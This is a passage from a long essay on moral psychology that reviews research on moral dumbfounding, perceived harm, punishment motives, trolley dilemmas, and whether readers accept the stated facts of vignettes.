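Royzman's team wanted to count dumbfounded people rather than direct objectors, so they treated the belief that norm-breaking is wrong in itself as a reason. That left 14 students who accepted that the act was harmless and held that harmless acts aren't wrong. Four of them had condemned Julie and Mark, and the researchers interviewed these four and pointed out the conflict. One withdrew her verdict, another kept it but gave up the principle that harmless acts aren't wrong, and a third said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The fourth admitted the inconsistency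 but changed nothing, so the researchers counted one person out of 53 as dumbfounded.

They also asked the students who thought norm-breaking wrong in itself for a deeper reason, and about 71 percent appealed to bad consequences for people in general. So Ben may be typical in holding the taboo because he thinks families depend on it.

Royzman and colleagues found that students' disbelief about the relationship predicted condemnation even when they controlled for disgust, while disgust added no significant predictive power once they controlled for disbelief. This counts against Haidt's view that revulsion produces the condemnation. It doesn't establish that disbelief produces it, though, because people like David would give the same answers.

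### Whether a reason on a list is the real one

In a 2017 paper, McHugh and his colleagues repeated the 2000 interviews and again found people who stood by their verdict while admitting that they had no reason for it. In 2020, McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied to Royzman's team in *Reasons or rationalizations*. They thought the team had eliminated such people from its results by two questionable steps.

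Before the follow-up interview, four of the 53 students counted as dumbfounded, which is significantly more than none. Afterwards, only one did. But summoning students and showing them that their answers conflict puts pressure on them to be consistent. If pressure can make people appear dumbfounded, it can also remove that appearance. This criticism is fair, although it hardly applies to the student who said he had never disapproved.

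The other mistake was to treat anyone who endorsed a reason as having judged for that reason. McHugh and colleagues illustrate this with two friends deciding how to spend an afternoon. John suggests a swim, and Pat says it's too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition will have filled the beach, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat endorses the crowd as a reason not to go, but he had decided before he heard about it. Similarly, a student may condemn the siblings first, then agree that their relationship might suffer when a questionnaire raises the possibility.

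McHugh and colleagues therefore required more evidence before they attributed a verdict to a reason. Participants had to write the reason down unprompted straight after the story, and also endorse it when the questionnaire offered it later. In the second and third studies, they also had to apply the harm principle elsewhere, by condemning boxing, contact sports and any activity that might injure those who take part. Everyone read a page that defended Julie and Mark by saying they had hurt nobody, and then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong for a reason they could give, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Choosing the last answer counted as dumbfounding.

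| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbfounded, out of all participants | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| After excluding all who endorsed a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| After excluding only those who endorsed and articulated it | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| After also requiring them to apply the harm principle | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

By the strictest test of what counts as a person's reason, 14 percent of the remaining participants were dumbfounded in the second study and 20 percent in the third. McHugh and colleagues conclude that dumbfounding is real but less common than the 2000 interviews suggested. Their best argument for the new criteria is that, in each study, more than half of the people who said there was nothing wrong with the act had endorsed at least one of the reasons for condemning it. Endorsing a reason therefore can't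 be enough to show that someone judges by it.

The requirement to apply the harm principle is much less convincing. Only one of the 111 people in the second study met all three requirements, but the harm principle they had to apply was that two people do wrong whenever they do something together that might hurt them. Hardly anyone believes this. Anna can think that boxers accept a risk of injury for the sake of a sport, and that Julie and Mark risked a lifelong relationship for one night's curiosity. So her approval of boxing doesn't show that her condemnation of the siblings rests on something other than harm. McHugh and colleagues concede that people may have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

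Articulation is a better but still imperfect test. If Clara has two objections and writes down only that incest is wrong, she may still expect harm and let that influence her judgment. The looser exclusions in the lower rows of the table therefore let back in people who doubted that the act was harmless. These people may be relying on a belief about harm even if they can't say why they condemn the act.

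The second row is the most useful for the question of direct objection. Across the three studies, it contains 118 people who said they could believe that nobody would suffer and who chose the principle that norm-breaking is wrong only if it does harm. The published counts imply that 85 of them said there was nothing wrong with the act. The other 33 (28 percent) still called it wrong, and 22 of these said they could give a reason. Royzman's team had found a similar share calling it wrong before the follow-up interviews, four out of 14 (29 percent).

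More than a quarter of the people who say they accept the story, and that only harm makes norm-breaking wrong, still condemn Julie and Mark. Some of them may have a direct objection to incest that they forgot when they chose a general principle, as one of Royzman's four interviewees did. Others may have passed the credulity check while doubting the story. The check asked whether they were "able to believe" that nobody would suffer, and a person can be able to believe something without thinking it likely.

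The two sides also interpret the remark "it's just wrong" differently. In Royzman's second study, six students began with remarks like this, and when asked to go on, all six explained that they were appealing to a rule. McHugh and colleagues answer that restating an intuition is not giving a reason for it. They add that, in their earlier interviews, people who made such remarks laughed and fell silent about as much as those who admitted to having no reason. The dispute affects how many people count as dumbfounded, but it matters less for finding direct objections, because someone who believes the act is harmless and says "it's just wrong" has a direct objection under either interpretation.

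### Samples from outside the West

Nearly all of this evidence came from Western students and online volunteers until McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the questionnaire to people outside the West. In China, 7 of 42 students (17 percent) said that what Julie and Mark did was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. In India, 33 of 181 people (18 percent) said the same. Both rates are close to those for all participants in the 2020 studies.

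A third sample came mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers thought the incest story was too offensive to use there, so they replaced it with Haidt's stories of the broken promise and the dead dog. About 9 percent of participants were dumbfounded by the promise story and 16 percent by the dog story.

American undergraduates are therefore not the only people who can't give a reason for their judgment. But the 2023 studies counted everyone who chose the dumbfounded answer, without excluding those who doubted that the act was harmless. They show how often people run out of reasons, but not what those people believed about the consequences.

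People's failure to give a reason for condemning Julie and Mark is weak evidence that harm played no part in their judgment, because some people also fail to give a reason when an act plainly kills someone. In another story in the questionnaire, a character pushes a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from hitting five others. In each of the three samples, between 19 and 26 percent said that this was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

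McHugh and colleagues suggest that such people learned to class an act as wrong through repetition, without ever discussing why. People seldom debate incest, so they get little practice in defending the taboo. This would explain why someone might struggle to give reasons, whether they had picked up a rule or a vague fear of what incest does to families.

### Victims found after the verdict

The 1992 study already contained signs that people look for harm because they have condemned an act. Participants named a victim in 38 percent of cases, sometimes a surprising one. One participant worried that the woman's flag would clog her sink. Haidt noticed that even articulate people struggled to say who had suffered and often sounded unsure of their answers. He suspected that they had reached a verdict first and then made up a victim to justify it.

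Participants who thought that the broken promise would hurt the dead mother's spirit were applying a belief about the dead that they might well have held before they heard the story, so they were not making up a victim in this sense. Royzman's team raise the same possibility about another story from the 2000 interviews, in which a laboratory assistant eats part of a corpse. Students may feel that the dead person can still suffer an indignity, but not say so because they find the idea childish.

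Haidt also found that whether an act would bother people predicted their verdict better than whether they thought it hurt anyone. Correlations with the three measures of condemnation ran from 0.30 to 0.43 for being bothered and from 0.21 to 0.37 for perceived harm. The difference is modest, and the comparison favours his view because being bothered by an act is already close to disapproving of it. People may also be bothered because they think someone will get hurt.

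In 2012 Peter DeScioli, Sarah Gilbert and Robert Kurzban also reported that people who condemned supposedly victimless offences tended to say that the offences had victims. Two years later, Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argued that people see these victims quickly and automatically. Their examples included having sex with a corpse and covering a Bible with feces. On their account, seeing an act as wrong already involves seeing someone suffer, whereas Haidt supposed that people construct a victim to win an argument.

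Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, fit this into a general theory that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm and that cultures differ over what they see as harmful. Some of Haidt's participants even said that the flag itself had suffered. Gray and colleagues give the example of Brahmins in India who condemned a son for eating chicken soon after his father's death. The Brahmins believed that the meal would keep the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which is clearly a belief about harm. But they also spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body. If pollution counts as harm merely because people condemn it, then no evidence could count against the theory, and the difference between Anna and Ben disappears by definition.

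Anna and David could both see a victim at once, so how quickly people see one doesn't show whether the harm belief or the objection came first. Royzman and colleagues accept that many of their students may have reasoned as David does, but reply that the students still sincerely believed in the harm and so had a reason for their verdict. This is a good defence against the charge that the students were dumbfounded, but it doesn't show whether the students would stop condemning the act if they stopped believing in the harm.

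If condemning an act tends to bring victims to mind, then someone who condemns an act and volunteers that it hurt nobody is more informative than someone who names a victim. A maid in Porto Alegre said that the woman with the flag had hurt no one but should be punished. Saying that nobody was hurt did not support her verdict, and no interviewer had argued her into it. The maid very probably objected to the act directly, though a belief about what holds a country together may have lain behind her objection. By contrast, a student who condemns Julie and Mark and expects them to fall out might be Anna, Clara or David.

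## Experiments that vary the stated consequences

Haidt's stories always leave the harm out, so they can't show how much a harmful ending would have changed readers' verdicts. To find out, a researcher can write a second version of a story in which someone gets hurt, and give each version to half of the readers, chosen at random. The two halves will have much the same values on average. If their verdicts differ, the cause must be the stated harm or something else the researcher changed with it.

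The formulas that gave Anna's weight on harm (k) and direct objection (d) from her answers before and after reading also work on the average answers of two groups that read different versions. Because each reader sees only one version, it is harder for them to guess what the researcher is comparing. Anything that raises both groups' scores equally, such as a habit of picking high numbers, cancels out of the estimate of k but not of d, so these experiments measure the weight on harm better than they measure the direct objection.

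These experiments also yield only averages. An average direct objection of 3.5 could mean that every reader objects moderately, or that half resemble Anna and half resemble Ben.

### Adding harm to a taboo act

In *Anger, disgust, and presumption of harm as reactions to taboo-breaking behaviors*, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007) gave 94 psychology students at the University of Kent three stories. One was about Julie and Mark, another was about a club whose members leave their bodies to one another for sex after death, and the third was about a scientist who grows a steak from her own muscle cells and eats it.

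Each story had three versions. In the harmless version of the incest story, the siblings have no regrets, go on to form lasting relationships with other people, and nobody finds out. In another version, they bitterly regret that night and never form a lasting relationship. In the third, their family finds out and is very hurt. Each student read all three stories, one in each version.

The students rated wrongness and harm on nine-point scales. On the harm scales, 5 meant that harm and benefit balanced. They rated their emotions from 1 to 8.

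| Version | Wrongness | Harm to others | Harm to self | Anger | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 6.92 | 6.07 | 5.95 | 3.77 | 5.32 |
| Harm to self | 7.51 | 5.99 | 7.24 | 3.62 | 5.08 |
| Harm to others | 8.31 | 8.00 | 6.49 | 4.97 | 5.92 |

Harm to others raised wrongness ratings by 1.4 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. But students condemned even the versions meant to be harmless, and they saw harm to others in those versions too, since their harm rating of 6.07 was significantly above 5.

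The averages allow a rough estimate of how much condemnation would remain if students had seen no harm. If wrongness rises in a straight line with both harm ratings, each extra point of harm to others adds about 0.6 to wrongness, and each extra point of harm to self adds about 0.5. If both harm ratings for the harmless versions fell to 5, their wrongness score would fall from 6.9 to about 5.8. If 5 on the wrongness scale means neither right nor wrong, more than half of the condemnation of the "harmless" acts would disappear.

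That estimate depends on how well the versions match, and they match poorly. In the harmful version of the steak story, the scientist serves the meat to her friends without telling them what it is. Students may have condemned the deception rather than the friends' distress, which would make the estimated weight on harm too high and the leftover objection too low. People like David would bias the result in the same direction, because their harm ratings follow from their objection instead of adding to it.

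A second experiment, with 182 students after exclusions, included an act that breaks no taboo. The scientist either grows the steak or develops a drug to improve memory, and she either tries it alone or slips it to her friends. Each student read one version. When she acted alone, students rated the wrongness of eating the steak at 6.39 and of drinking the drug at 5.29, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. When she slipped it to her friends, the ratings for the steak and the drug did not differ significantly.

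This experiment also supports the suspicion about deception. Involving the friends added 4.7 points to students' ratings of whether the scientist had violated anyone's rights, but only 1.4 to their ratings of harm. Part of that difference may be due to the harm scale, which let students offset harm against benefits to science.

Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla suspected that people presume harm to justify their anger. In the first experiment, angrier students saw more harm to others in the harmless stories, and disgust did not help predict how much harm they saw once the researchers controlled for anger. But students might equally have been angry because they saw harm. To find out which came first, the researchers asked half of the students in their later experiments to remember a seven-digit number while they read and answered. If people condemn an act quickly and then work out whom it wronged,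 distracted students should condemn it just as much but find fewer wrongs.

The third experiment used only the harmless versions and analysed data from 95 students. They rated eating the steak 6.12 for wrongness and drinking the drug 5.27, and distraction made no significant difference to these ratings. Undistracted students thought that eating the steak violated other people's rights more than drinking the drug did. Distracted students saw no such difference but still condemned eating the steak.

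This is fairly good evidence that some people reason as David does. But the students inferred violated rights rather than harm, and they rated the actual harm to others no higher for the steak than for the drug. Each group had only about two dozen students, and in the second experiment distraction had no significant effect on the rights students inferred. The special role of anger is also doubtful. *Disgusting but harmless moral violations are perceived as harmful*, a later paper by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, reported that a harmless taboo violation was more closely related to disgust than to anger, and that disgust helped explain why people presumed harm.

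### Realized and risked harm

A reader can believe these harmless endings and still condemn the acts for their risk, as most people would condemn a drunk driver who hit nobody. Realized harm is the harm an act causes, and risked harm is the harm it might have caused, given the chances at the time.

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) argued in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* that the dumbfounding interviews had ruled out only actual harm. An interviewer who reminds a student that Julie and Mark came to no harm hasn't denied that they took a risk.

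The researchers turned the siblings into first cousins so that fewer people would give the act the highest possible score. They then asked 238 Americans online how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences. The answers correlated at 0.64 with ratings of wrongness. The correlation was 0.42 for a story about a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a corpse. In two further samples, of 205 and 200 people, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 across six stories.

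Four of these six stories stated that nobody involved ever suffered any harm or ill effects, but the average rating for the chance that the act could have caused harm was still between 4.1 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Some readers may not have believed the endings, but a reader who did could still think the act had risked harm.

Disgust correlated more strongly with wrongness than risk did in five of the six stories (0.80 against 0.61 for the cousins), so these correlations don't show that risk matters more than disgust. They also don't distinguish Anna, who condemns the act because it seems dangerous, from David, who thinks it is dangerous because he condemns it.

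Stanley and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 636 people each read one story. Half then read three ways the act could have caused harm. For the cousins, these were that their contraception could have failed, sex could have damaged their relationship, and friends and family could have found out. The rest read three irrelevant ways events could have differed, such as the cousins going to Switzerland. Reading about possible harms raised the wrongness rating of the cousins' act from 4.57 to 5.04 out of seven (0.23 standard deviations) and that of the act in the flesh-eating story from 6.11 to 6.46 (0.29 standard deviations).

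So at least some people condemn these acts more when they think about the risk. The effect is small, but people who had already thought of pregnancy and family rows would have learned nothing from the list, so the weight they give to risk could be much larger than the effect suggests. The researchers didn't ask this sample how likely harm was, so k can't be calculated. They also put the list of dangers directly before the question about wrongness, and some participants may have guessed that they were expected to give harsher ratings. Nobody read a version without the risk, so the lower scores of 4.57 and 6.11 don't measure direct objection.

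Risk also complicates the estimate from the Kent students. Someone who condemned Julie and Mark only for the risk could rate the harm at 5, and the calculation would count this as a direct objection. An experiment could avoid this mistake by varying risk separately from outcome. It would need one version in which the siblings escape a real danger and another in which there was never any danger.

### Punishment that deters nobody

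People who want a thief jailed may believe that prison prevents theft or think the thief deserves prison even if it prevents nothing. Researchers can separate these motives by changing what the punishment would achieve and seeing whether people still impose it.

In *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law* (1993), Baron and Ritov asked students, retired judges, economists and others to set penalties and compensation for hypothetical injuries. In some cases, the injurer paid the penalty to the government and the government compensated the victim, so participants could punish the injurer without helping the victim. The penalties they chose generally didn't depend on whether punishment would deter anyone. But they set higher penalties when the victim would receive the money, so at least one consequence mattered to them.

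Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, looked for facts that should matter to someone who punishes to deter crime but not to someone who punishes because the offender deserves it, or the reverse. The chance of detection and the publicity a punishment gets both matter for deterrence, but neither changes what the offender deserves. To a thief who weighs risks against gains, a one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison is about as bad as the certainty of one year, so rarely detected crimes need longer sentences to deter them. Publicity matters because a punishment that nobody hears about can't deter other people.

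An offender's motive, by contrast, affects how much punishment he seems to deserve. A man who embezzles to pay for a lavish life seems to deserve more than one who takes the same sum to help his company's underpaid workers overseas. Remorse can't be used to separate the two reasons for punishing, because it affects how much punishment an offender seems to deserve and also suggests he is less likely to offend again.

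In the first study, 336 people were highly sensitive to the seriousness of the offence and other facts about what the offender deserved, but insensitive to the likelihood of detection and to how common the offence was. A second study, with 329 people, supported the same conclusion. In the third, 351 people expressed a strong preference for deterrence as a reason for punishing, but then chose sentences that seemed to depend only on what the offender deserved.

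*Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) reported two earlier experiments on prison as a way of keeping dangerous people off the streets. Participants, including 54 students in the first experiment, gave longer sentences for more serious offences but not for offenders who were more likely to reoffend. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found in two nationally representative samples that people support laws based on deterrence in the abstract but reject what those laws lead to, so simply asking people why they punish would have given the wrong answer.

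So when punishment had less to achieve, people went on punishing about as much as before. Most of these experiments don't test whether they would do so even if they believed that punishment achieved nothing. A person can favour prison because it deters crime without having worked out that rarely detected crimes call for longer sentences. She may also think that the worst crimes are the most important to deter. Her sentences will then rise with seriousness, just as they would if she cared only about desert, so this is another identifiability tie. Baron and Ritov's result is less open to this objection, because they asked about the deterrent effect itself. Surveys on the death penalty suggest the same thing as their result.

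People who punish offenders because they deserve it can still be responding to harm, since the amount of harm done is one of the main things that determine what an offender deserves. The punishment that persists in these experiments doesn't depend on future benefits, but it may still depend heavily on a belief about past harm.

### Refusing at one level and accepting at another

Most of these researchers asked for ratings or sentences, which preserve differences that a yes-or-no question would hide. Clara scores the siblings' act at seven when she expects some harm and at four when she expects none. If she calls an act wrong only when her score is above five, she will say the harmless version isn't wrong, and a researcher will mistake her for Anna. With a threshold of three, she will call both versions wrong and look like Ben.

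Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, found that many people give different verdicts at different levels of harm. They asked 110 people about a man who can save others from a terrorist attack only if one or more bystanders die. Each person read one case. When 99 people had to die to save 100, 27 percent thought he should act. This rose to 48 percent for killing one to save two, and to 80 percent for killing one to save 100.

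Of the people asked about killing one person to save two, 48 percent agreed, compared with 80 percent of those asked about killing one to save 100. Because the groups were random, the 32-point gap implies that about a third of such people would refuse to kill one to save two but agree to kill one to save 100. That is more than half of the 52 percent who refused to kill one to save two, so a researcher who asked only that question might have wrongly concluded that everyone who refused objects to killing whatever the consequences. These figures are very approximate because most groups had fewer than 30 people, and they are inferences from comparing groups, since nobody answered both questions.

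The wording of the case made about as much difference as the numbers. In another study, the man could stop a missile from hitting a house, but the explosion would kill people in a field below. Eighty percent of those asked about killing one person to save two now said he should act.

Ryazanov and colleagues interpret the pattern as threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule against killing gives way once enough is at stake. On this reading, people differ in where they set the threshold. But the same shares would result if each person instead weighed an objection to killing against the lives saved, so the shares don't show which of the two people are doing.

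The results do count against the idea that the objection to the whole act is fixed, however many people are killed. If it were, a net gain of 100 lives from killing 100 people to save 200 ought to outweigh it far more often than a net gain of one life from killing one to save two. Yet among 135 people, 49 percent favoured killing one to save two, 48 percent favoured killing ten to save 20, and 59 percent favoured killing 100 to save 200, differences well within chance. The study could have missed a modest effect, but the objection seems to grow with the number killed. A person's direct objection, measured with a story about two siblings, may therefore be a poor guide to their view of a practice involving thousands.

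The weight people give to harm isn't constant either. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), about half of 1,019 participants considered a plan that would certainly save two people but add 25 percentage points to four bystanders' risk of death. On average, the added risk would cause one death, whatever the starting level. Participants rated the plan from −5 (certain that it is wrong to carry out) to 5. The average rating was 1.55 when the risk rose from zero to 25 percent, 1.19 from 25 to 50, and 0.89 from 50 to 75. When the risk rose from 75 to 100 percent, the average fell to −0.55, and people on the whole rejected the plan. In a follow-up with 329 people, the final level of risk strongly affected the ratings, but how much of it the plan had added made no significant difference.

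If condemnation of taboo acts works the same way, the formulas for a partial change of belief can give wrong results. Suppose Clara starts out certain of harm and some evidence lowers her estimate to 75 percent. Her condemnation might fall steeply because certainty matters so much. A researcher who assumed it would keep falling at that rate as her estimate dropped further would overestimate her weight on harm and underestimate her direct objection.

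Stating a probability doesn't determine how much harm people see, either. Ryazanov and colleagues asked 222 people how harmful these plans were. The participants rated the plan that ended in certain death as more harmful than the one that raised the risk of death from zero to 25 percent. This difference in perceived harm statistically accounted for just under a third of the difference in their verdicts. Members of the same team reported in 2018 that readers may also replace a stated certainty with their own guess.

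Finally, people's answers depend on whether they see one version or two. The team asked 395 people about plans that raised the four bystanders' risk by different amounts. Those who judged only a plan that raised it from zero to 95 percent mostly rejected the plan (−1.85), while those who judged only a plan that raised it from 95 to 100 percent mostly accepted it (0.75). Yet people who compared the two side by side had no significant preference, although the first plan would add 3.8 expected deaths and the second only 0.2. Ryazanov and colleagues treat the side-by-side answers as people's considered judgments. But a direct comparison may simply draw attention to the words "100 percent", and people who overlook a difference of 3.6 expected deaths have not necessarily thought harder about the harm.

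## Whether people accept the stated facts

A researcher states that Julie and Mark came to no harm in order to get a judgment of a harmless act, but readers may not give one. Anna may think the siblings probably suffered anyway. Another reader may believe the ending but take it as evidence of the siblings' character, and condemn them for that. A reader who finds the story offensive may refuse to imagine it.

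### Readers who keep their own odds

Psychologists have studied disbelief most closely with dilemmas in which someone can kill one person to save several. These dilemmas usually state what each choice will lead to, and researchers have usually assumed that participants accept the stated outcomes as certain. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies, with 968 people, that tested this assumption. Even when told that an action would have a particular result, participants substituted their own estimates of how likely it was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

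Doubts about the stated facts make it harder to compare people's verdicts on two stories. Most people think that a bystander shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, but that he should flip a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Many researchers attribute the difference to the intention behind the push or its physical directness, but readers may also doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. Ryazanov and colleagues warn that features such as intention may affect verdicts partly by changing how likely an outcome seems.

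Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked people for estimates as well as moral judgments. In their car dilemma, a truck driver near a cliff can swerve into a bystander or hit a stopped car and send the five people inside over the edge. In their hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man, James, off a cliff. Of the 112 people in the first experiment, 82 percent thought it morally better to kill the bystander, but only 47 percent thought it better to kill James. Participants were told who would die but not who would survive, so they had good reason to wonder about the survivors.

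Shou and Song therefore added the missing assurance in a second experiment, with 401 people. The text now said that if the participant pushed James, he would die and the five hostages would live. This wasn't enough to make participants trust the gangster to keep his word. The published regression implies that they gave the hostages only about a 40 percent chance of surviving if James was pushed, compared with about 74 percent for the people in the car if the truck swerved. Among those who had to choose one of the two deadly options, 73 percent favoured killing in the car dilemma and 41 percent in the hostage dilemma. Once Shou and Song controlled for participants' estimates, the difference between the dilemmas was no longer significant.

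Participants might have made up these estimates to defend the choice they had just made. To check this, Shou and Song asked some people for their estimates before the choice, and offered others an extra option in which nobody died, such as playing for time until the police came. About nine in ten of the people offered the extra option took it, so they had no deadly choice to defend. The estimates were much the same in all three groups. This is good evidence that people didn't make up the estimates to defend their choices, but it doesn't rule out that some people, like David, believe in a harm because they object to the act. Someone who takes the extra option may still find pushing James repellent, and may therefore think it would achieve nothing.

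Shou and Song conclude that participants' estimates can't fully explain why people refuse to kill, because by their calculation, nearly everyone who refused had given estimates that implied killing would leave more people alive. But their printed formula subtracts some of the expected survivors instead of adding them. If we add them, the average estimates imply that about 2.1 of the six people in the hostage dilemma would survive if the participant pushed James, and about 2.0 if not. An average participant who cared only about saving lives would have had almost no reason to push him. A researcher who assumed that everyone accepted the story, in which pushing James kills one person and saves five, would have mistaken this participant's refusal for an objection to killing.

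In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) gave 18 dilemmas to 84 people. The stories used the word "will", but only 14 percent of participants' answers gave a 100 percent chance that killing one person would save the other five. When participants estimated the chance that the one person would die, 38 percent of their answers were 100 percent. Even after the researchers controlled for these estimates, the odds that a participant favoured killing were about 3.5 times as high in dilemmas like the switch as in dilemmas like the footbridge. Many people's verdicts therefore seem to depend, like Clara's, partly on what they expect to happen and partly on what the act is.

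The word "will" may be part of the problem, because people often use it for what they expect rather than what is certain. Shou and colleagues gave eight of the dilemmas to another 272 people. About half read statements such as "the five workers will survive", while the rest read statements such as "100% chance five workers survive". Across the seven dilemmas with listed results, the second wording raised support for killing by an average of about nine percentage points. Support for pushing the man off the footbridge rose from 36 to 43 percent.

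The researchers infer that participants had read "will" as less than certain. This is probably right, but they report no estimates from these participants to confirm it. Changing "the individual will die" to "100% chance of one death" also altered more than the certainty. Some participants may have been more willing to kill because the victim now sounded like a statistic.

People take at least some account of the odds they are given. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment about a rocket that would destroy a missile before it killed five people, but might kill others. The researchers varied the number of people at risk and their stated chance of death together, so that the expected number of deaths was always one. Participants' answers depended on how many lives the rocket could be expected to save for each life lost, regardless of whether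 it put many people at a small risk or a few at a large one. To answer this way, they must have used the stated chances.

Stating a fact therefore often moves people's beliefs part of the way toward it. But the claim that nobody suffered may be especially hard to convey, because people seem readier to believe bad news than good. In Shou and Song's second experiment, participants gave the deaths mentioned in the text an average probability of 77 percent, and the survivals only 54 percent. Averaged over the 18 dilemmas of the 2020 study, the figures are about 78 and 68 percent. The story of Julie and Mark consists almost entirely of good news. More emphatic wording might not help, because nobody can be certain that two people will never regret something, whereas an engineer could perhaps be certain that a switch will divert a trolley.

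### What one fact suggests about others

A reader who believes the ending may also infer things it doesn't state. Suppose a researcher writes one ending in which Julie and Mark stay close and never regret what they did, and another in which Julie can no longer bear to be in the same room as Mark. Some readers of the unhappy ending will suspect that he pressured her that night. Say that 60 percent of them do, compared with 10 percent of those who read the happy ending, and that the suspicion adds four points to a reader's condemnation score. The suspicion then accounts for 4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2 points of the difference between the two groups' averages. If the unhappy ending raises the average score by five points, only three are due to Julie's distress, but the researcher will attribute all five to it.

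The happy ending can also mislead researchers, because readers who don't object to incest may still condemn the pair as callous for breaking a strong taboo without feeling uneasy.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examine how political science experiments violate information equivalence, the requirement that readers' other beliefs stay the same across versions of a text. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it, because each group draws its conclusions from a different text. Dafoe and colleagues expect violations to be common, because people who know something about the world use one fact as evidence for others. For example, someone who reads that a country is a democracy will think it more likely to be in Europe. Dafoe and colleagues also reviewed survey experiments built on scenarios and found any sign that the researchers were aware of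 the problem in only 14 percent of them.

When an invented case leaves out a detail, readers can supply their own, and they may supply different details for different versions of the case. This counts against a defence philosophers often give of invented cases, that they leave out distractions. Jeff McMahan, for example, argues that such cases can exclude every irrelevant feature, whereas real historical cases bring their associations with them (quoted in Klampfer 2018, *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*).

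Researchers can detect this with what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test. They ask about something the changed fact could not have caused and check whether the answers differ between versions. In the siblings' case, they could ask how likely it is that Mark had bullied Julie as a child. Events after the night in the cabin could not change her childhood, so if readers of the unhappy ending think bullying more likely, they have used the ending as evidence about the siblings' past.

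Dafoe and colleagues tried this on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was about to build a nuclear bomb. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not, and all said whether they would support an attack on it. They also answered ten questions about what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion, race, oil, trade and alliances. Among people who read the plainest version of the story, the two groups' answers differed on all ten.

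The researchers then compared three remedies. Telling readers that the situation was general and not about any country in the news made no noticeable difference. Stating some of the background, namely the country's military strength, trade and alliances, narrowed the differences on those points and on closely related ones but seldom removed them. Large differences remained on religion, race and wealth.

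The most effective remedy was to let chance decide the fact in question, which Dafoe and colleagues call an embedded natural experiment. In this version, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. Either the bullet hits the president's head and the army seizes power, or it hits his shoulder and the democracy survives. Respondents can't infer anything about the country's religion or oil from where the bullet lands. The differences in background beliefs shrank on most questions, even on the points that the other version had stated outright.

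The method doesn't always work so well. In one experiment, participants read about a firm that gave out free childcare places by lottery. Those who read that they had won still thought better of the firm than those who read that they had lost. The researchers suggest that losing may have led people to infer that the firm offered very few places.

People were less willing to attack a democracy in all of these versions, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the version with the assassination attempt. So if readers draw extra conclusions, that doesn't necessarily mean the main result is wrong.

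Christopher DeSante's 2013 study examined why Americans support welfare more readily for white applicants than for Black ones. DeSante gave the applicants names such as Emily or Latoya and stated how good they were as workers. He hoped to remove the differences that came from beliefs about work, so that any remaining differences would show racial animus. When Dafoe and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that stating the quality of the applicant's work made most of the relevant beliefs, such as those about past employment, similar for white and Black applicants. But readers still made different guesses, depending on the applicant's race, about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. A researcher who treats the condemnation that remains after the facts are stated as direct objection takes the same risk, because that condemnation may come from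 a belief the stated facts didn't address.

Haidt's story relies on stating background facts, such as the two contraceptives and the well-kept secret. But a story becomes less plausible as the writer adds more assurances, and Royzman's students already doubted the ones in Haidt's version. An added detail can also encourage unwanted inferences. If both versions mention that Mark is five years older than Julie, the unhappy ending will suggest even more strongly that he pressured her.

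An experiment could also leave the harm to chance. Suppose Julie describes the night in a letter she never means to send. One group reads that the letter burns in a house fire. The other reads that a removal firm delivers it to her parents by mistake, and they are devastated. Readers learn nothing about the siblings' characters from either accident, so the difference between the two groups' scores should reflect only the parents' distress.

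But both versions now contain the same risk that somebody will find the letter, and Anna may condemn the siblings for that risk even in the harmless version. Letting chance decide the outcome therefore works well for measuring how much weight people put on actual harm, but not for measuring direct objection, which requires a story without any danger. A writer can also use chance to remove a particular danger in advance. A childhood illness that left Mark infertile, for instance, would rule out pregnancy without suggesting that the siblings planned the act, though readers could still expect them to suffer emotionally.

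### Readers who will not play along

Readers who accept dragons and time travel in a story may still reject its moral claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces this observation to David Hume, who wrote in 1757 that he could enjoy old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, but not poems that describe vicious conduct without condemning it. Richard Moran named it imaginative resistance in 1994. In the same year, Kendall Walton gave the example of a story which says that Giselda was right to kill her baby, because it was a girl. Readers accept that Giselda killed the baby, but not that she was right.

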